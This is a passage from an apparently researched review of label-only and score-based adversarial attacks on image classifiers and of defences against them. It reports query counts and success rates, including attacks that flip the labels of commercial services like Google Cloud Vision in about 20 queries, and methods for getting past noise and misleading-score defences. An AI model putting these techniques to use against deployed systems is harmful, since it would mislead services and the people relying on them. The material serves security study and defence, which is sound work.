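4. Turn in that direction and repeat from step 2 until the perturbation is small enough or the queries run out.

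For step 3, Sign-OPT, the ray-search method described earlier, estimates how g(v), the distance to the boundary in direction v, changes as v tilts. The attacker spends one query on each of the random directions n₁ to n_N, typically 200 of them, and combines the answers:

∇g(v) ≈ Σᵢ sign( g(v + τnᵢ) − g(v) ) · nᵢ,

where τ is the size of the tilt. In the three-input model, lowering x₁ alone reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.25. If the attacker tilts this direction slightly towards a higher x₂ and moves 0.25 again, the model answers B, so the boundary is now closer. A tilt towards a lower x₂ gives A.

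*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack for general models. It proposes random steps near the boundary instead of making an estimate in step 3, and rejects any that make the model classify the image correctly again. The final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks, but the random walk needed a great many queries. HopSkipJump (2019) tries small random changes at a boundary point and uses the resulting labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. It then moves away from the boundary on the misclassified side and uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original image.

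Because they follow the boundary, all of these attacks also get around gradient masking.

### Why real networks take more queries

An attacker would need 150,528 points to determine a flat boundary in the space of 224 × 224 colour images. At ten queries per point, that is 1.5 million queries, or about 42 hours at ten images a second. A real network's boundary curves, so even a perfect estimate is valid only near the point where the attacker made it.

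Without scores, an attacker's gradient estimate is only modestly less accurate. With 200 random directions and an image of this size, the typical cosine between a sign-based estimate and the true gradient is about 0.029, as calculated earlier. With exact score differences instead of signs, it would be √(200/150,528), or about 0.036. By this measure, 200 labels give about as good an estimate as 128 scores. A label-only attacker needs more queries mainly because they also have to find the decision boundary and keep returning to it.

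The number of pixels matters much more. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, HopSkipJump succeeded 99.7% of the time with a limit of 0.031, using 1,022 queries on average. On ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50 it succeeded only 19.9% of the time, even with a higher limit of 0.05. Mahmood and Rathbun took both results from the paper that introduced RayS, a rival attack.

Attackers can reduce the number of values they have to search. Xu and colleagues tested a version of their attack that draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 values (3 × 56 × 56) instead of 268,203. After 10,000 queries to Inception-v4, this reduced the average l₂ distance between the adversarial and original images from 9.3 to 3.9. This works because useful perturbations often change neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so a coarse pattern still captures much of the gradient.

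Attacks were already searching a smaller space in 2020, and recent progress under the l₂ norm has been uneven. One of those earlier attacks, QEBA, reached 3.7 after 10,000 queries in the same experiment, slightly better than the 2025 method. Against Swin Transformer, the 2025 method was clearly ahead, at 4.0 compared with QEBA's 7.0.

An attacker doesn't need the whole gradient either. In the three-input model, an attacker who knew all the signs would need a limit of 0.143, and one who left x₃ alone would need 0.167, because the third weight contributes little. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from SignHunter, an earlier score-based attack. Getting the signs right for the 20–30% of values with the largest gradients was enough to succeed on more than 70% of images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

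Blind guessing still wouldn't find those signs, so the attacker has to build the pattern piece by piece, using the answers.

### From thousands of queries to dozens

RayS, published in 2020, considers only perturbations that move every value by the same amount, up or down. Strong l_∞ perturbations often have this form. In the three-input model it would work like this:

1. Raising all three inputs never produces class B, however far the attacker goes.
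2. Lowering x₁ while raising the other two reaches class B at a distance of 0.2, so RayS keeps this change.
3. Lowering x₂ as well gives class A at a distance of 0.2, so RayS undoes it.
4. Lowering x₃ instead reaches the boundary at 0.143, the smallest possible distance.

On an image, RayS reverses the direction of change for whole blocks of values, starting with half the values at a time and moving to smaller and smaller blocks. Liu and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the model's smoothness, that this process approaches the sign of the true gradient if the errors in choosing blocks stay small. With enough queries, a label-only attacker can therefore come close to the perturbation that FGSM calculates from the parameters. The proof doesn't extend to stronger white-box attacks such as PGD.

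RayS uses many of its queries for binary searches that measure distances precisely. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these searches by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one fools the model, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the boundary lies in either direction. If both succeed, the distance is shortened until one fails or the attack reaches a set number of tries.

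RayS and ADBA both start by raising every value in the image. Liu and colleagues found a better starting pattern that requires no queries. They divide the image into small blocks and measure how much each spatial frequency, from broad gradations to fine detail, varies between blocks. They then generate random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keep only the sign of each value. This helps because ordinary classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. On ResNet-50, the average l_∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 along this pattern and 0.354 along ADBA's starting direction. A typical attack using this pattern therefore begins close to the usual limit of 0.05.

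The search that follows groups neighbouring values that have the same sign and reverses each group together. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, this leaves about 11,000 groups instead of 150,528 separate values. On a vision transformer with a budget of 500 queries, ADBA succeeded on 75.5% of images. Replacing only its search or only its uniform starting pattern left that rate unchanged, while replacing both raised it to 85.5%.

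Liu and colleagues ran all the attacks on the same kind of target, an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with an l_∞ limit of 0.05 and 200 test images. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded within the budget:

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS (2020) | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
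| ADBA (2024) | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The improvement is greatest at small query budgets. At 50 queries, the new attack succeeded more than twice as often as ADBA, and with 200 images that gap is far too large to be chance. At 1,000 queries the gap was only four percentage points, which could be partly noise. HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 23.0% at 3,000 queries to 21.0% at 5,000, although a larger budget shouldn't make an attack worse.

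The number of queries needed also varies widely between images. With a budget of 5,000 queries, the new attack needed 180 on average, but half of its successes took 39 or fewer. At ten queries a second, 39 queries take about four seconds. An attacker who can choose which image to alter can pick one that needs few queries.

These figures are for the version that uses about 15 queries to choose a block size for each image. A version with a fixed block size fooled the model on 37% of images within ten queries. But Liu and colleagues chose that block size because it gave the best average success rate, so an attacker facing an unfamiliar model might do worse.

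Liu and colleagues' results for RayS and HopSkipJump are close to those that Mahmood and Rathbun took from the original RayS paper, for the same architecture, dataset and limit. Liu and colleagues measured a 100% success rate for RayS with an average of 522 queries, compared with 99.8% and 574 queries in the RayS paper. For HopSkipJump, they measured a success rate of 21.0%, compared with 19.9%. They therefore don't seem to have weakened these two attacks to make their own look better. No other group appears to have repeated their results for the new attack yet.

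If these results hold up, hiding confidence values no longer makes attacks much harder on a model like this. The label-only attack's average of 180 queries falls between the two published averages for Square Attack, 73 and 401, though the papers may not have used identical models. A query limit would also have to be tight. A limit of 50 queries would have stopped about five in six RayS attempts but fewer than half of those by the newest method in the table.

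Other models were harder to fool. A large CLIP model classifying photographs of objects in unusual settings was fooled on 39.5% of images within 50 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, again with a limit of 0.05. An ImageNet model trained to resist adversarial examples was fooled on 48.5% within 1,000 queries, about half the rate for the ordinary ResNet-50.

All these attackers could set every pixel to an exact value, unlike someone who can only rearrange a scene in front of a camera.

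### Tests on commercial services

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial services that label images, using photographs from ImageNet. They compared their method only with ADBA, because each query cost money. With an l_∞ limit of 0.05, the results were:

| Service | ADBA: success | ADBA: average queries | Liu and colleagues: success | Liu and colleagues: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
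| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent DetectLabel Pro | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu General Image Recognition | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

The query averages count only successful attempts. When Liu and colleagues doubled the limit to 0.1, their attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on every service, with 16 queries on average. Choosing the block size takes about 15 queries on an ordinary model, so the starting pattern, or something very close to it, must have been enough for many of these images.

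On the undefended ResNet-50, the same attack succeeded on only 39.5% of images within 20 queries. It would be surprising if large commercial services were so much easier to fool than a standard research model. The test may be more lenient for the services, because a labelling service chooses from a large vocabulary and several labels may fit the same picture. An untargeted attack only needs to change the top label, so replacing "dog" with "puppy" might count as a success even though both labels are correct. The results table also gives no query budget, so the success rates are hard to compare with those for ResNet-50.

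The tests show that an attacker can change a commercial service's top answer with about 20 queries, without knowing anything about its model. They are weaker evidence that the attacker can cause a harmful mistake, because making a service accept a forbidden picture or mistake one person for another requires a particular wrong answer.

### Targeted attacks

Attacks need many more queries when they must produce a particular wrong class rather than any wrong class. Mahmood and Rathbun list two score-based attacks on the same ImageNet classifier, ResNet-34, with an l_∞ limit of 0.05. Both also use other models to help. TREMBA needed 27 queries on average for an untargeted attack and 443 for a targeted one, and P-RGF needed 328 and 5,498. The targeted attacks took about 16 or 17 times as many queries and succeeded at least 98% of the time.

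An attacker who sees only labels must also find an image that the model assigns to the target class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often attacks that change every pixel value by the same amount can do this. They took the signs of the difference between the original image and a random picture from a class other than the target, then moved the original in that direction as far as the pixel range allowed. This reached the target class 0.5% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten. When they used a picture from the target class instead, the rates rose to 10% and 39%.

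Their attack, GuidedRay, therefore starts with at least one picture that the model already assigns to the target class. It rotates, crops or recolours the picture or adds noise, takes the signs of its difference from the original image, and spends one query to test whether that direction leads to the target class. Once it finds one that does, it shortens the distance using RayS. Yuan and colleagues compared it with earlier methods, giving each a budget of 5,000 queries and all except RayS the same target-class picture:

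| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, limit 0.03 | ImageNet, DenseNet-121, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 allows pixel values to change by up to 51 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, which a person would easily notice. Even so, the best attack failed on most images. RayS never succeeded, although its untargeted version had fooled ResNet-50 on every image with the same budget and a quarter of the limit. The comparison is somewhat unfair because RayS was designed for untargeted attacks and was not given a picture of the target class.

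A targeted attacker benefits from having some data, even with unlimited queries. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose from 40.2% to 77.4% when the attacker had 30 pictures of the target class instead of one. The attacker doesn't need the developer's training data, since any suitable picture that the model assigns to the class will do.

Adversarial training made targeted attacks even harder. GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial examples, compared with 81.0% against the ordinary network.

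Xu and colleagues found a smaller difference between targeted and untargeted attacks when the goal was a small l₂ distance. Their best targeted attack on Swin Transformer needed 20,000 queries to get about as close to the original image as an untargeted attack did in 10,000. On Inception-v4, the targeted attack needed 15,000 queries to reach an average distance of about 10, while the untargeted attack needed 4,000. Valentin's attacker, at ten queries a second, would take about 33 minutes to make 20,000 queries, so the extra queries matter mainly to someone whose queries are limited.

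A targeted attack on the runway model might take fewer queries than one on a classifier with a thousand classes. The position estimate can be wrong in only two directions, and an attacker who wants the aircraft to steer left can check after each small change to the input whether the estimate has moved the right way. None of these experiments attacked a model that estimates a position, so the number of queries needed is unknown.

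## Defences that leave inference open

Valentin considers inference-only attacks very hard to mitigate without severely restricting inference, but he doesn't spell out why. The attacks just described suggest an argument:

1. A model is useful only if it answers.
2. Each answer tells the attacker something about where the decision boundary lies.
3. The attacker chooses the inputs, so they can pick those whose answers tell them most.

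With enough queries, the attacker can therefore learn whatever they need. One gap in this argument is that "enough" may be a very large number. For example, an attacker might try random patterns of raised and lowered values on a CIFAR-10 image until one has a cosine of at least 0.1 with the true gradient. By a rough normal approximation, they would need about 50 million patterns for an even chance of finding one. Liu and colleagues' formula for a number that is certain to be enough gives about 15 trillion. Structured attacks need only a few hundred queries because they build the pattern piece by piece, but the argument doesn't guarantee that such a shortcut exists.

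The other gap is that the model may have no errors close to the image. In the three-input example, changing each input by less than 0.143 never alters the answer. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.1 will fail, even if they know every weight.

A developer who leaves inference open can therefore either make the answers less informative or remove the nearby errors.

### How many queries an attack must take

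*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box attacks as the two ends of a scale measured in queries. It defines query complexity as the smallest number of yes-or-no queries with which some attacker can, with 99% probability, do at least half the damage that full knowledge of the model would allow. Damage is the share of inputs the attacker can get misclassified. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct answers and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples.

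Their main lower bound comes from counting. The answers to q yes-or-no queries can come out in at most 2^q ways, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans of attack. Suppose that any one plan works against at most a share p of the models that training could have produced. All the plans together then work against at most 2^q · p of them, so an attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ needs

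q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / p ).

Suppose an attacker knows the three-input model's current score and the sizes of its weights, but not their signs. If all eight combinations of signs are equally likely and each requires a different perturbation, p is 1/8 and the attacker needs at least three queries to be certain of success.

The bound is high when the decision boundary depends on which examples happened to be in the training data, as it does for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training example. On a task with two classes lying along parallel lines, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries an attacker needs against this classifier grows in proportion to the number of training examples. If the developer separates the classes with a single straight line, the attacker can find that line with two binary searches, regardless of the number of examples.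 A support vector machine, which puts the line midway between the classes, leaves no errors within the attacker's reach once it has enough examples, so queries don't help.

The results for neural networks are weaker. Głuch and Urbanke consider a small network that separates points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. In earlier experiments with 500 dimensions, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet small perturbations could fool it on about half of inputs. For a simplified version of the network's errors, Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d. They expect about d² queries to be enough, because the boundary is an ellipsoid with roughly that many parameters. If the constant factor is close to 1, that is about 250,000 queries for 500 dimensions, which would take about seven hours at ten queries a second.

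They also show that accuracy can raise the bound. If a model's error rate is δ and an attacker with full knowledge could fool it on a share η of inputs, the attacker needs at least

log₂( η / (3Cδ) )

queries. The constant C limits how much more likely than average any point near the data is to be misclassified, taken over possible training sets. With C = 1 and η = ½, an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ guarantees about 64 queries, and an error rate of 1% guarantees about four. For a model of ordinary accuracy, the guarantee is therefore almost worthless.

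All these bounds assume that the attacker finishes querying before learning which inputs they must alter. Valentin's attacker can query the model about the image they want to change, which Głuch and Urbanke treat as a separate question. The newest label-only attack averaged 180 queries per image on an undefended ResNet-50 with 150,528 input values.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, study an attacker who has the harder task of finding an adversarial example for every point in a given set that has one. They show that if the attacker can do this with a short list of queries fixed in advance, a developer can learn a robust model from relatively few examples. The existence of such an attack is therefore partly good for the defender, although the theorem doesn't make an existing model safer.

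Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any classifier and at most doubles its error rate. But its guarantee against k queries holds only for perturbations roughly k√d times smaller than the gap between the classes, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

### Withholding or rounding scores

A developer can make a model's answers less informative by returning fewer scores. Hiding every score but the highest does little to hinder an untargeted attack. Suya and colleagues explain that most such attacks need only the score of the correct class, which stays the highest until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the class the attacker wants normally starts with a lower score, so the attacker can't see whether that score is rising.

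In Suya and colleagues' test with up to 100,000 queries, mentioned earlier, the attacks were targeted and the model returned its top class and that class's score. The two attacks that used the score started from a picture of the target class and made it more like the original image while keeping the target class on top. SignFlip, the label-only attack that mostly beat them, also kept the target class on top but ignored the score.

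Withholding scores can still help. Suya and colleagues also report that the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded. The gap may have narrowed since then. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) cites GSBAK, a 2025 attack designed for models that return only the top few scores. For untargeted attacks on undefended models, the newest label-only method needs about as many queries as Square Attack, which uses scores.

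Rounding scores removes less information than withholding them. In the random search on the three-input model, the attacker saw scores of 0.5, 0.725, 0.125 and 0.425 before the answer changed. Rounded to one decimal place, these become 0.5, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4, and the attacker makes the same choices. Rounding hides only score changes smaller than the rounding increment, so an attacker can often get around it by making larger changes to the input.

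Neither measure suits the runway model. The aircraft needs the position estimate itself, and an estimate rounded to the nearest ten centimetres would still show an attacker whether they were pushing it metres off course.

### Random noise and repeated queries

The developer can also make the answers unreliable by adding random noise to the input, to the values inside the network or to the scores it returns. Noise in the returned scores doesn't change the predicted class, so it gives no protection against label-only attacks. Noise in the input or inside the network can also change the class, especially near the decision boundary.

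If the developer of the three-input model adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input, the score varies with a standard deviation of about 0.23. An attacker who wants to know whether to raise or lower x₃ has to detect a difference of 0.15 between two scores, and a single comparison gives the right answer only 68% of the time. Submitting each version 25 times and comparing the averages raises this to 99%, but takes 50 queries instead of two. The noise would also give about 1.5% of ordinary users the wrong class for this input.

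Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight query-based attacks and found that a little input noise neutralised most of them with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, think such results overestimate how well small noise works, because the attacker can adapt. The defence's success depends on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's trial steps. When the two were equal, an attack called NES, which estimates gradients from random directions, almost never failed against a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker can't enlarge the steps indefinitely, though, because large steps give a poor estimate of the gradient.

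Qin and colleagues also tested averaging. They used stronger noise and let the attacker submit each trial image once, five times or ten times, with 10,000 queries in all for each picture. The table shows how often the attacks failed:

| Attack | Dataset | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Square Attack | ImageNet | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
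| NES | CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| NES | ImageNet | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

Averaging roughly halved Square Attack's failures. It helped NES little, and on ImageNet it made NES slightly worse, because the repeats used up queries that the attacker could have used for further steps. When Qin and colleagues raised the total query budget in proportion to the number of repeats, NES failed on 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images with ten repeats. Its successful attacks took 5,763 queries on average, up from 1,448 without repeats. Valentin's attacker could make that many queries in less than ten minutes.

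Averaging therefore weakens the defence but doesn't always defeat it. Qin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason: part of their bound on the attacker's error remains even after infinitely many repeats. But it is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that a cleverer attacker must do badly.

*ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop people copying classifiers, avoids the problem of repetition by making the alteration depend only on the input. Someone who submits the same image a thousand times gets the same altered answer each time, but an input that gets a wrong answer will also get it every time. This doesn't necessarily stop someone who is looking for adversarial examples, because if the alteration changes unpredictably from one image to the next, they can average over many barely different images instead.

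### Misleading scores

A developer can also change the scores deliberately while leaving the predicted class as it is. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, or AAA, is a defence from 2022 that works this way. Let L be the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, which the attacker wants to bring below zero. The original version of AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each, so that the attacker sees

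2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 1, an attacker who lowers the true margin from 0.5 to 0.2 sees it rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and throws the improvement away.

An attacker who knows about the trick can try to raise the margin instead. Another version of AAA therefore replaces the reversed lines with a wave that rises in some places and falls in others. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes an attack that gets past this version too. The attacker lowers the visible margin until progress stops, then tries to raise it until that stops working, and keeps alternating. This tactic reduced the accuracy under attack of a model defended by AAA from 61.7% to 41.5%.

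Fu and colleagues' own defence removes the smooth stretches that an attacker could follow. It divides each interval into narrow bands and assigns them alternately to two lines, one rising and one falling. With suitable settings, true margins of 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 appear as 0.685, 0.165, 0.545 and 0.225. An attacker who reaches 0.45 then rejects the next two improvements because both appear worse than 0.165. They report that on ImageNet this protected the model better than either AAA or random noise, even under the strongest adaptive attack they tried. AAA also looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for it, so the new defence needs independent testing.

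Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't affect label-only attacks, because it leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Any attacker can ignore the scores, so defences that return misleading scores can at best protect the model as well as returning no scores would.

Defences that disguise a model's outputs may also harm its users. Valentin wants a certified model to report its uncertainty accurately, so that the system can reject doubtful inputs. A runway model that disguised its position estimates would be useless for steering, unless the developer could keep the true estimates inside the aircraft and show the false ones only to outsiders.

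### Adversarial training

The remaining defences try to remove the nearby errors themselves. If they succeed, it doesn't matter how many queries the attacker makes or what the model returns. The best-known method is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as

min_θ E_(x,y)~D [ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. For each batch of training images, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model to find damaging perturbations, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the perturbed images. Because the attack takes several gradient computations per image, training takes several times as long as usual.

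The method has improved since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% under the stronger AutoAttack with the same limit. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise this only to about 90%. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at a similar figure, because some perturbations within the limit change what the picture shows.

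These results are for white-box attackers, and an attacker with only inference access does worse. Against the label-only attacks described earlier, adversarial training roughly halved the success rate of the newest untargeted method and nearly stopped a targeted one.

Qin and colleagues compared adversarial training with random noise under Square Attack. They allowed 10,000 queries and an l_∞ limit of 0.05, and chose the attacker's step size and number of repeats to suit each defence. "Attack fails" is the share of images that the attack couldn't get misclassified:

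| Defence | CIFAR-10: normal accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack fails | ImageNet: normal accuracy | ImageNet: attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2.0% | 74.9% | 0% |
| Random noise | 93.6% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| Noise, with the model fine-tuned to tolerate it | 92.4% | 37.8% | 71.2% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 49.9% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise | 87.4% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% |

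On CIFAR-10, noise alone raised the model's error rate on unattacked images from 3.4% to 6.4%, and almost nine in ten attacks still succeeded. Combining noise with adversarial training worked far better than either alone. On ImageNet, even the combination stopped fewer than four attacks in ten and lowered accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points. The limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) is generous, and the models are from 2021 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. But the loss of accuracy is a serious objection to using this defence in a landing system, which makes most of its decisions when nobody is attacking it.

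Part of this loss may be unavoidable. Valentin cites work suggesting that robustness can conflict with accuracy. Głuch and Urbanke cite a stronger result by Bubeck and colleagues. It shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some tasks no algorithm can efficiently learn a robust classifier. Those tasks are artificial, and people's ability to recognise slightly altered pictures suggests that ordinary vision isn't one of them.

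Adversarial training also prepares a model mainly for the kind of perturbation used in training. A network trained against faint changes to every pixel has not been trained to handle a bright sticker on the runway.

### Certified defences

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one, so certified defences aim for a proof of robustness. An algorithm called a verifier takes an image x, a set of permitted perturbations and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the model's output meets the condition under every permitted perturbation. For the runway model, the condition might be that the position estimate stays within one metre of the true position.

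The earlier calculation of the smallest successful attack on the three-input model is such a proof, because it shows that the answer stays A for any ε below 0.143.

Deep networks are harder to verify because each ReLU neuron may switch on or off as the input changes. An exact verifier has to account for the possible combinations, a problem that is NP-hard and quickly becomes unmanageable as networks grow. Faster verifiers calculate a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value and pass these ranges from layer to layer, but the ranges are often too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two terms separately computes a range of −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate through the layers, so the verifier may fail to prove something true, although it never certifies anything false.

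Randomised smoothing gets around this difficulty by running the model on many noisy copies of the image and returning the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class comes up with probability p, no perturbation with an l₂ norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice the developer estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

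With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The label-only attacks on ImageNet described earlier counted as successful at an l₂ distance of up to 12.3, about 21 times R. More noise increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. Each answer also requires many runs of the model. Qin and colleagues add that the majority vote gives an attacker steadier answers, which make gradients easier to estimate. This doesn't matter inside the certified radius, where there are no adversarial examples to find, but it may help the attacker just outside.

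### Valentin's case against requiring proofs

Valentin would not require such proofs for certification, partly because they cover so little of the input space. Suppose each input has d values between 0 and 1, and a verifier has proved that the model is safe within an l_∞ distance of 0.1 of a particular image. The protected region is a cube with sides of 0.2, so its volume is 0.2^d, while the whole space has a volume of 1. For the 8 × 16 pixel runway images mentioned earlier, d is 128 and the protected share is about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁰. Proofs for a million images would raise it only to about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴. Proofs that use other l_p norms with the same radius cover even less.

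Valentin notes the main counterargument in a footnote. Almost all of the cube is meaningless static, and real images occupy only a tiny part of it. If runway images varied along just five directions, for example, a region of the same width might cover 0.2⁵ of them, or about one in 3,000, and a few thousand proofs could cover a large share. He knew of no study that had tested whether this happens with real data.

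The volume calculation would also count against the tests on sample images that Valentin wants developers to run, because individual images have no volume. Those tests are still informative because new images come from the same source as the test images. In the same way, a verifier that can certify 95% of a random sample of runway images can probably certify about 95% of new ones from the same runways and conditions. The relevant measures are how many realistic images the verifier can certify and for how large a perturbation.

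His other conceptual objection, that l_p limits don't match real disturbances or attacks, is harder to answer. The proof has to cover huge numbers of perturbations that no camera would record, which makes it difficult to certify a radius large enough to matter. It still doesn't cover an extra line painted on the tarmac. Researchers have produced proofs for rotations and for some changes in meaningful features of an image, but Valentin found those proofs severely limited.

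He also doubted that verifiers could handle realistic models, based on a 2021 competition in which 12 teams tried nine sets of problems with up to five minutes per case. For each set, exactly one team's verifier solved every case, but it was not always the same team. The networks were small. One, which advised aircraft on avoiding collisions, had 300 neurons and five inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks, which classified images of 32 × 32 pixels, had at most four residual blocks, the units that make up a ResNet. The smallest network in the original ResNet paper had 18 by Valentin's count. The proofs for the CIFAR-10 networks covered changes of at most 1/255 to each value. These results are five years old, so they probably understate what verifiers can do now.

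Speed matters because a proof would be most useful to an aircraft if it were made in flight. Suppose a verifier shows that the position estimate changes by less than a metre for every image within ε of the one the camera has just delivered. If an attacker altered that image by no more than ε, the proof also covers the original, so the attack moved the estimate by less than a metre. The system could then accept certified images and reject the rest, without knowing whether anyone had tampered with them. But verification that takes five minutes per image is too slow for a landing aircraft.

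Valentin treats adversarial training and other empirical defences as optional improvements, because he could not say what level of robustness a regulator should demand. A regulator could at least ask for the results of a fixed set of attacks with a stated perturbation limit and number of queries. But any number of queries the regulator chose would be arbitrary if the attacker had unlimited access to the device.

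## Restricting inference itself

The defences described so far let anyone query the model as often as they like. A developer can also limit who may query it and how often, and can cut off users whose queries look like an attack. These restrictions are easiest to enforce when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because every query then passes through software the developer controls and comes from an account the developer can close. Valentin doesn't say how severe the restrictions would have to be to stop inference-only attacks.

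### Rate limits, delays and prices

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account may make in a given period. With a limit of 100 a day, the time an attack takes depends on its length and on how many accounts the attacker has:

| Attack | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 queries | half of the first day's allowance | one query each from 50 accounts |
| 10,000 queries | 100 days | one day |

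The limit delays a 10,000-query attack by over three months if the attacker has only one account. It doesn't delay a 50-query attack, and 50 queries are enough for the newest label-only attack to fool an undefended ResNet-50 more than half the time. That attack uses 180 queries on average, which would take two days.

A rate limit only spreads queries out over time, so a patient attacker can still make as many as they need. A permanent cap on each account would be stricter, but it would have to be very low because the same attack sometimes succeeds within ten queries. Few customers would pay for a service with such a low cap.

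Commercial limits can be far looser than 100 queries a day. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's Cloud Vision service at the time allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, at $1.50 per 1,000. A 10,000-query attack would have taken under six minutes and cost $15, and a 50-query attack would have cost less than eight cents. Google would have had to charge $2 per query to make the shorter attack cost $100, and a customer labelling 10,000 holiday photographs would then have paid $20,000.

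Delaying each answer slows an attack less when the attacker can send queries in parallel. A one-second delay makes 10,000 consecutive queries take about 2.8 hours, but many of an attacker's queries don't depend on one another. Sign-OPT, for example, typically tests 200 random directions before each step, and an attacker could submit all 200 at once unless the service also limited simultaneous queries.

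### Accounts, identity checks and selected users

Limits on each account do little if an attacker can easily open more accounts. A developer can make this harder by asking for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless assumes that an attacker has many accounts and IP addresses, citing measurement studies which found that online attackers commonly use large numbers of fake (Sybil) accounts.

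In February 2026, Anthropic accused three other AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to train their own models on the answers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a cap of 1,000 per account might hardly have slowed the companies down.

A stricter policy is to admit only selected users, such as known companies or vetted researchers. Developers have restricted some of their strongest language models this way, mainly because they feared that criminals would use them to break into computers. Selected users can still leak what they receive, as happened with the weights of LLaMA. But if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw access later. The drawback is that the policy shuts out everyone outside the selected group, including independent researchers who might have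 found the model's errors.

These measures target copying and misuse rather than adversarial examples. Copying a model takes many queries, so a developer can look for unusual volumes or groups of accounts that behave alike. An attacker who wants a single adversarial image may need fewer queries than an ordinary customer sends in an hour, so monitoring query volume probably won't expose them, although vetting users can keep them out.

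### When only flagged queries are costly

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argued in 2023 that attacks on systems that filter out forbidden material, such as malware or banned pictures, should be measured by the number of queries the filter blocks. A blocked query may lead the operator to slow down or close the attacker's account. Most studies instead count all queries, including those the filter lets through, which have almost no consequences for the attacker.

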